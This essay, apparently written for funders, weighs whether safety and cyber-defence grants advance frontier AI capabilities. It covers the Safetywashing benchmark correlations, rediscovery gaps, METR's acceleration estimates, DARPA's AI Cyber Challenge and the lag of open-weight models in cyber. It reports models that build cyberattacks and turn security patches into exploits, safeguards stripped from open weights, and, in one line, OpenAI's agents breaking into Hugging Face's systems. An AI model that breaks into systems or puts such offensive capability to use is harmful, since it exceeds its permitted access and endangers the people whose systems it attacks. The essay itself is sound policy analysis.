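Hendrycks later co-authored *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which used data to test whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on a range of capability tests. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they treated it as each model's general capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is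 the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers called any correlation below 40 per cent low. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
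| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

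Ren and colleagues count QuALITY and GPQA as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They complain that this research has increasingly meant process-based feedback and better mathematics scores. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The WMDP result also matters for defensive projects because it suggests that general progress gives models more knowledge that attackers could use.

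A funder cannot predict from these correlations how much a safety project will improve capabilities, because they compare different models instead of measuring what one project does to a model. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA because they know more, but teaching a model to avoid misconceptions would not necessarily make it better at programming. The method also uses only rankings, so even a correlation of 90 per cent doesn't measure how many days a project would bring the frontier forward.

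One of the study's examples shows the difference between comparing models and comparing methods. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had only a 20.1 per cent correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that becomes small when a model is very accurate, so more accurate models tend to get better scores. But researchers can still use the score to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

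A low correlation doesn't rule out an externality either. More capable models were not better at resisting jailbreaks, so jailbreak resistance looks like a safety problem separate from capabilities. But a company with a good defence against jailbreaks might release a powerful model sooner. As with RLHF, this would affect deployment and investment, and the effect would not show up in a correlation between test scores.

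The study is more useful as a warning about grant proposals. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for funding. They also found that plausible verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. A funder should therefore be cautious about accepting an applicant's own estimate of φ, the share of a project's work that is relevant to general capability, without supporting measurements.

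## Would frontier labs have found it anyway?

Somebody else would probably have invented Muon or RLHF sooner or later. A project that finds a method first is therefore responsible only for the time until somebody else would have found it. Suppose a method saves frontier labs $50 million a month, and a rival would have discovered it six months later. The project's marginal contribution is $300 million, even if the labs use the method for 20 years. In general:

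marginal contribution = value per month × months until rediscovery

The same rule limits how long a lead lasts. Most of the lead the method gave the frontier disappears by the time somebody would have found it anyway. A little remains because the people who would have rediscovered the method can work on something else. If a lab would have spent $1 million finding it, the saving equals about 28 minutes of OpenAI's research spending at its 2025 rate.

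The earlier estimate of 43 minutes, for a grant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a month-sized improvement, did not account for the chance that someone else would have found the method later. The estimate is too high unless nobody else would ever have found it.

### How often do scientists make the same discovery?

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Sociologists call such cases multiples. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 of them in 1922, and Robert Merton collected more than 260 in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton observed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, because scholars had been independently describing it since at least the early 19th century.

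Merton thought that discoveries were normally made by more than one person independently, and that those with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. One of his reasons, according to a review by John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, was that scientists care so much about being first that they must expect others to get there soon. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly argued that separate teams had arrived at almost all major inventions at about the same time.

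Lists of famous cases cannot show how often people independently make the same discovery, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy on New Things Under the Sun, gathers studies that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 per cent said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications in a similar period.

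The most careful measurement comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They deposit each result in a shared database, which hides it from rivals until publication, usually two to six months later. A second team that deposits the same structure during that time must have worked independently. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5 per cent of all projects. After submitting a paper, a team had about a 3 per cent chance of being beaten to publication. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed 27 per cent on average. Scientists' fear of rivals is therefore weak evidence for Merton's view, at least in this field.

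These rates imply that a second discovery would often take years. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, New Things Under the Sun calculates a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. The protein data suggest a faster pace, because the 3 per cent chance covers only a few months. If that chance stayed constant, half of all structures would have a second discoverer within about 4 to 11 years. It probably doesn't, because a rival who is nearly finished will publish soon, while one who hasn't started may take much longer.

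An average over all research is also a poor guide to the methods that matter most here. Many papers and patents have no rival because few people wanted the result. But every frontier lab wants cheaper training, so someone else would probably find a better optimizer much sooner than they would find a typical paper's result. This is partly reassuring for a funder, because labs would often soon have made the discoveries that help them most.

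### Ideas that nobody found for years

Counting races cannot detect an idea that everyone missed. Historians have better evidence from periods when political conflict separated groups of scientists. After the First World War began, scientists cited papers from the other side 85 per cent less often, relative to the number available. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike each year until the war ended. The two groups increasingly worked on different subjects instead of repeating each other's discoveries.

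The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on that kind of problem. Many capable people can therefore want an answer for decades without finding it.

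*Novelty Requires Explanation* (2018) suggests approaching such gaps by asking why nobody had the idea before. Sometimes few people were looking. The essay gives the example of test-case reduction, which means shrinking an input that crashes a program to the smallest version that still crashes it. Its writer wouldn't be surprised to have put in 1 to 5 per cent of all the hours ever spent on the problem. A new idea in such a small field might otherwise have waited years. In other cases, the idea builds on a recent discovery, so nobody could have had it much earlier and several people may be about to have it.

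Funders of defensive projects often choose neglected problems, so frontier labs are less likely to be pursuing the same ideas. It is probably rare for such work to help train general models too, but when it does, its effects could last much longer than those of another improvement to a popular optimizer.

### What frontier labs keep to themselves

Secrecy makes the gap harder to estimate, because an outsider cannot tell whether a lab has already made the discovery. For example, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key encryption in 1973, but GCHQ did not reveal his work until 1997. Three academics in the United States published the same method in 1977, and everyone outside the intelligence agencies got it from them.

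A more recent case in AI is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 while keeping most of the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, and Mark Chen of OpenAI said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Four months is only a rough measure of the gap, because OpenAI must have had the ideas well before its announcement, and DeepSeek already knew from the announcement that reinforcement learning could produce such a model.

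Labs believe that some of their private knowledge would help competitors. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. Labs also have better models than they release. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's recent acceleration is much clearer when its unreleased models are included.

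None of this evidence shows how many months lab methods are ahead of published ones, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. A funder should allow for the possibility that the leading lab already has a method, in which case publishing it helps the leader's rivals but does not improve the best model in the world. A funder should also allow for the possibility that only a lab further behind has it, in which case publishing it helps the leader too and advances the frontier.

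Secrecy also makes the gap differ between labs. Suppose three labs are searching for a method, and each would take two years on average to find it alone, with the same chance of success every month. On average, the first lab would find it after eight months and the last after about three years and eight months. An outside discovery would therefore save every lab eight months if labs published their methods, but it would save the slowest lab more than three years if they kept them secret.

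### How fast is research inside the labs?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so gaps measured in past decades may be longer than today's. The best outside evidence on this is METR's study, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

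The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, or that their earlier scores may have been too low. A funder interested in the whole frontier should give the 1.4 figure some weight.

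METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But labs also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power to test their ideas. Allowing for this cuts AI's estimated share to less than half. The cause of the acceleration makes little difference to how soon a lab would rediscover a method, because more experiments lead to earlier rediscovery either way. It matters more for small teams, which can afford AI agents more easily than thousands of chips.

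The speed-up in finding methods is probably larger than the speed-up in overall capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if better methods alone doubled the overall pace, labs must be improving them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour × compute, and a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but people are often bad at judging their own productivity.

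OpenAI has measured how its researchers use AI agents. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often agents completed tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
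| Success on tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain all of this improvement, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though some of that time may have produced little of value. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models.

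According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more computing power. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI did not estimate how much faster its methods were improving overall, so its figures support METR's conclusion only indirectly.

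### Does faster research shorten the gap?

If labs find methods 2.5 times as fast, a simple estimate is that every rediscovery gap shrinks by the same factor, so a two-year gap would become just under ten months. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, so the gaps could become even shorter.

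The effect probably depends on the kind of idea. As in Prime Intellect's speedrun, agents are better at varying known methods than at producing new ideas, so a lab may soon find any improvement close to its existing work. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Labs may therefore still take a long time to find a small team's unusual idea on their own, but that could change.

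The same tools also help the small team. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much labour with the same compute would produce about 3.5 times as much progress. A team that got this boost for free could find several times as many methods for the same grant.

The speed-up from AI is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A $1 million grant would cover one person's usage at that rate for 20 months, with nothing left for a salary or experiments. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and its researchers can use new ones before anyone else. Small teams will therefore probably get a smaller speed-up than the labs.

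Faster overall progress also shortens a method's lead, just as growing lab budgets do. If the pace of progress doubles, an improvement that used to be worth a month is worth about 15 days. But the world then has half as long to prepare for a dangerous capability, so each lost day does about twice as much damage to the preparations.

### A gap of two years and a gap of two months

Suppose a project finds a method that puts the frontier a month ahead, and a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. The method can bring the capability forward only if the capability arrives before somebody else would have found the method. If somebody else would have found it two years later, the chance of that is 40 per cent, so the discovery brings the capability forward by an average of 12 days. If somebody else would have found it two months later, the chance is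 about 3 per cent and the average is one day.

If labs find methods 2.5 times as fast and overall progress doubles in speed, the gaps shrink by a factor of 2.5, the method is worth half a month, and the danger arrives within two and a half years instead of five.

| Pace of research | Gap | Chance that the danger arrives during the gap | Lead | Average time brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 years | 40% | 30 days | 12 days |
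| Original | 2 months | 3% | 30 days | 1 day |
| Faster | 9.6 months | 32% | 15 days | 5 days |
| Faster | 24 days | 3% | 15 days | 10 hours |

These figures apply to a project that has already found the method. At the original pace, a grant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it would bring the danger forward by an average of about 17 minutes with the two-year gap, or about a minute and a half with the two-month gap. Both are well below the 43-minute estimate, which did not account for rediscovery.

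At the faster pace, each minute matters about twice as much. If the small team works no faster than before, the estimate for the longer gap falls to seven minutes, and the grant's side effect would be about 20 per cent less harmful than before. If the team instead finds methods 2.5 times as often, its chance of success rises to 1 in 400, the estimate returns to 17 minutes, and the side effect would be about twice as harmful as before.

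## What does an open release change?

An open release can help smaller developers, defenders and attackers even when it does not improve frontier labs' models. Dividing a grant by frontier spending does not measure those benefits.

A project pays to build something once, and after an open release anyone can copy it for almost nothing. A $1 million tool costs $100,000 per user if it has ten users and $100 per user if it has 10,000, so a project's budget is a poor guide to the release's total effect. Users still have to pay to run their copies, which can be expensive enough to deter many of them.

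### The Pile

The Pile is a large collection of English text for training language models. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released it at the end of 2020, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but published neither its weights nor its training data.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) explains that most large language models at the time learned mainly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages of uneven quality. Earlier research suggested that more varied text would give models broader knowledge, so the group combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and books. The dataset contains 825 GiB of text, or about 260 billion tokens.

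To test the Pile, researchers trained identical models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal samples of the Pile, a filtered version of Common Crawl and the raw version. The Pile model did best on a set of Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 5.6, compared with 8.3 for the filtered version and 11.8 for the raw one. The Pile includes Wikipedia, so some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the style, although the researchers removed passages that overlapped with the test. The Pile and filtered Common Crawl models were about equal at predicting the last word of a passage.

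EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J on the Pile in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, and published the weights of all three. Microsoft and Nvidia used much of the Pile to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. Meta used parts of it for OPT and used the Pile's largest collection of books for the first LLaMA model in 2023. The Pile was a low-budget release, and it also made other inexpensive research easier. The university researchers who designed H3 trained their larger models on it.

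Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta could have assembled a similar collection themselves, so the Pile probably saved them some work rather than making their models possible. Volunteers and university groups had fewer alternatives. The Pile may also have influenced the leading labs, since any lab could act on what Gao and colleagues reported. They found that GPT-3 did badly on academic and technical text, and predicted that a model of that size trained on the Pile would be better at research and software tasks. The dataset matters less now, since it would be under 2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

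The Pile was not a defensive project, but its creators accepted that it "could potentially accelerate AI timelines." They gave three reasons for going ahead, none of which depends on the project being small: halting AI development is extremely difficult, researchers can solve alignment only by building and testing systems, and powerful models must learn to read objectionable text without imitating it.

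### The right baseline for attackers

A funder can judge whether a release advances the frontier by comparing it with the best model any lab has, and whether it adds offensive capability by comparing it with the best tool attackers could otherwise get.

Suppose a lab has a private system that finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a set of test programs, and the best public system finds 40 per cent. A grant then pays for a system that finds 60 per cent, and the project publishes it. The frontier stays at 90 per cent, but attackers without access to the private system can now find 60 per cent of the flaws instead of 40, and so can defenders and smaller developers.

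Attackers can already use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can also try to get around the restrictions on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that these restrictions can fail. A funder's baseline for judging an open release should include both kinds of model, but not the models that labs keep to themselves or the billions that labs spend on research.

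The baseline also differs between attackers. A foreign intelligence service with its own models may gain nothing from a tool that would greatly help a small criminal group.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's competition led to the best-documented open release of AI systems for cyber defence. Teams had to publish their systems as open-source software to compete in the August 2025 final and accept prizes from the competition's $29.5 million fund (DARPA, 2024).

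Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven finalists, who had come through from 42 entrants. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They differed in design, but a typical one works like this:

1. It searches for flaws by running the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs, a standard technique called fuzzing. A language model suggests inputs that would reach untested parts of the code. In most of the systems, a language model also reads the code and marks suspicious passages.
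2. It confirms a flaw by producing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
3. It writes a repair and rebuilds the program, then checks that the input no longer causes the fault and that the program still works normally.
4. It links the proof and the repair in a report for the program's developers.

The scoring favoured repair. A working repair earned up to six points, while a proof earned at most two. A report that linked the wrong items could lose seven points.

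The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

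DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per successful submission, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. Together the teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. Neither average includes the engineers' time.

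These results probably did little to advance general AI capabilities. The teams relied heavily on existing language models, and their main achievement was combining them with established testing tools. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models and divided the work into small steps that cheaper models could handle.

### Who has used the released systems?

All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year later the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Without spending controls, running one of these systems can cost more than $1,000 an hour. Three teams did release standalone versions, and a fourth wrote a guide to running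 its system locally.

Chin and colleagues built a common framework for such systems and adapted Atlantis to it. The adapted version found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. The researchers work mainly at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so this is only weak evidence that outsiders could do the same.

The finalists themselves have used the technology more widely. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered them another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Theori, which came third, now sells a version of its system. Trail of Bits works with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices, but had to build an entirely new system to do it.

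These accounts concern defenders, so they provide no evidence about whether attackers have used the systems. The technical obstacles would hinder attackers too, but an organised group with good engineers could overcome them more easily than a small water utility could.

### How far do open models trail the frontier?

A release adds less if attackers would soon have had something equally good. Suppose open models reach a given capability *L* months after closed ones, and a release gives attackers what the best closed models could do *d* months ago. Then:

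time brought forward for attackers = *L* − *d* months

If *d* is larger than *L*, the release adds nothing, because attackers already have a better open model.

For general capability, *L* seems to be a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates four months for the period since January 2026. Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

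The figures for cyber skills matter more here. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares new open models with the older closed models they most closely match. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model from about seven months earlier. The gap for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

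In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry) measured a similar gap for GLM-5.3, the next version. Its index differs from AISI's tests, so comparing the two does not show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

| Measure | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
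| Cyber skills | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

An average lag can hide large differences between models. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

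GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. They consider Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about five months earlier, the first model able to do this. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their criticism of the model's safeguards deserves some caution. But they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

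Governments also expect rivals to catch up soon. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has cyber capabilities like those of the leading US models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Limits on access to such models still gave Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing time to find thousands of flaws before a comparable open model appeared. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in June by arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that there was little point in debating these limits.

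### What a short lag does to the estimate

Suppose that the lag *L* is six and a half months and a release gives attackers what the best closed models could do two months ago. The release then brings that capability forward by four and a half months, compared with eight months if the lag were ten. A shorter lag therefore makes the release less harmful, but four and a half months is still about 7,000 times the 28 minutes that the budget-share calculation gives for a $1 million grant.

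Few small projects could release anything that good. A more realistic example is software that improves the results of any model it uses. If it makes each model perform like one released two months later, it puts attackers two months ahead, even when the lag is short. They keep that advantage until they would have built similar software themselves, or until newer models no longer need it. Most of DARPA's finalists used a component that can send requests to models from different companies, so a user could probably switch to better models as they appeared.

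The advantage from using the DARPA finalists' systems has probably faded. The teams published them in 2025, when open-weight models were much weaker. By September 2026, an attacker could use GLM-5.3 for many of the same tasks without the finalists' software.

The lag also depends on what other people choose to publish. If every project released its work because someone else soon would, those releases would help keep the lag short. A funder can use the current lag to estimate the effect of one release, but the lag might change if many funders changed their policies.

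### Do defenders gain more from openness?

Supporters of open release often reply that it helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders are numerous and many have little money. Volunteers who maintain widely used software, for example, cannot spend as much as a large criminal group. CSIS recommends making some defensive tools open source and funding the groups that need them, such as small businesses and local utilities.

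Open tools can be cheaper for defenders, but attackers pay the same low prices. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 using a closed model to search for flaws and learn little from the results. In AISI's network tests, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did much worse.

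The case for a defender's advantage is stronger when one repair protects many people. If a volunteer fixes a flaw in a program that thousands of companies use, all of them can install the new version. Defenders may also be able to use open models in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the defences that stop one attack can stop millions more.

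A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. DARPA's competition supports this objection. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed it. Some operators did not understand how the system would work for them, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. A lower price would not solve any of these problems.

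Finding flaws faster can make defenders' work harder. Chin and colleagues describe how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, complained that Google was sending them valid reports without fixes. A tool that also writes and tests fixes is much more useful to maintainers, and attackers don't need the fixes.

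The argument for openness is strong when a few maintainers can use a tool on behalf of millions of people, but weaker when thousands of hospitals and utilities must each install something to become safer.

Evidence from the wider release of open models is still hard to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public evidence of serious harm, before a wave of reports of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the original view but is nervous about it. The reports could mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit, that defenders are finding and fixing more of them, or both.

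### Findings, code, data and weights

"Open release" covers several decisions. A project can publish the flaws it finds while keeping its software private, or publish software without the data behind it.

Findings are usually useful to attackers only until people install the repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But publishing a repair can still help attackers, so the time between publishing it and delivering it to users should be as short as possible.

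Code stays useful longer, because people can apply it to new programs and combine it with better models, but it can stop working when the services it depends on change. A project could publish the part that writes and tests repairs while restricting the part that searches for flaws. DARPA's finalists did not design their systems for this, and Chin and colleagues found that none had parts that others could easily separate and reuse.

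DARPA also planned to publish the competition's challenges and records of how the systems performed. This data may affect general capability more directly than the systems' code, because a lab can train a model on it. The organisers had written most of the planted flaws so that they would not already be in the language models' training data. Once the challenges are public, future models may be trained on them.

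Releasing a model's weights lets people adapt it and run it in private. Cisco, for example, has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for flaws. AISI warns that after such a release, users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban users or withdraw the model. A developer can move from restricted access to an open release later, but cannot reverse an open release.

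## Can a small project change what frontier labs work on?

A small project's benchmark, prize or working demonstration may persuade a frontier lab to spend its own money differently, even if it gives the lab nothing to copy. If a $1 million project led OpenAI to redirect 0.1 per cent of its $19 billion research budget, that would be $19 million.

The lab would otherwise have spent the $19 million on other research. If that research was about as useful, redirecting the money would hardly move the frontier as a whole. Even if the full $19 million were additional spending, it would bring the frontier forward by only about nine hours.

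A small project can have a much larger effect on one skill than on frontier AI as a whole. If labs spent $100 million a year on AI that finds software flaws, another $19 million in one year would bring that skill forward by up to ten weeks. The choice of skill can also affect the frontier. Labs use coding models in their own research, so moving money from image generation to coding may speed up much of their other work.

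### What has to go right

A small project can advance frontier capabilities by changing what a lab works on only if the lab notices the project, had not already planned the same work, and improves the underlying skill rather than just its score on a test.

If there is a 25 per cent chance that the lab notices, a 20 per cent chance that it had no such plans, and a 50 per cent chance that it improves the skill itself, the chance of all three is 2.5 per cent. The project then moves $475,000 on average, which is less than half its own cost. These percentages are invented, but they show that low probabilities can cancel out a multiplier of 19.

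As with rediscovered methods, the project's effect depends on when the lab would have started the same work anyway. If it would have started a month later, the project redirects only a month's spending.

### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), created by a team mostly at Princeton, is probably the best-known university benchmark that frontier labs have adopted. It tested whether language models could repair real software, whereas the usual coding test at the time, HumanEval, consisted mainly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve.

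SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report problems. In one task, a web framework called Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break, and the model has to stop it doing so. The researchers built the benchmark in three stages:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 12 popular projects written in Python.
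2. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, and that also altered the project's tests.
3. They ran those tests with and without each change, and kept the cases where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each, a model receives the problem report and the program, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It solves the task if the changed program passes all the tests. The programs average 438,000 lines of code and the human repairs changed an average of only about 33, so finding where to make the change is much of the difficulty.

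The project took a few months and little money. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang recalls sketching the idea with Carlos Jimenez on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. They spent most of the next three or four months making the results reproducible. They couldn't afford to pay people to write tests, which OpenAI had done for HumanEval, so they looked for tests that developers had already written.

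Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge support from the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle. Karthik Narasimhan, one of the researchers, won an early-career award from the foundation in 2023. Waters (2023), in *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing*, puts such awards at around $600,000 over five years. It isn't clear whether that award paid for SWE-bench, but the full amount would be only about a thirtieth of $19 million.

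### How labs came to report it

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks. Yang remembers people saying that the benchmark seemed impossible. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, most people ignored it until the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. Someone at Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks earlier to say that the company had scored well on it.

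Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly sampled tasks, or 13.86 per cent. Devin could explore the program, run code and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes, while the earlier models had to write a repair in one attempt. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the underlying models had improved. But the comparison got attention, and Latent Space credits Devin's launch with starting an "arms race" in coding agents.

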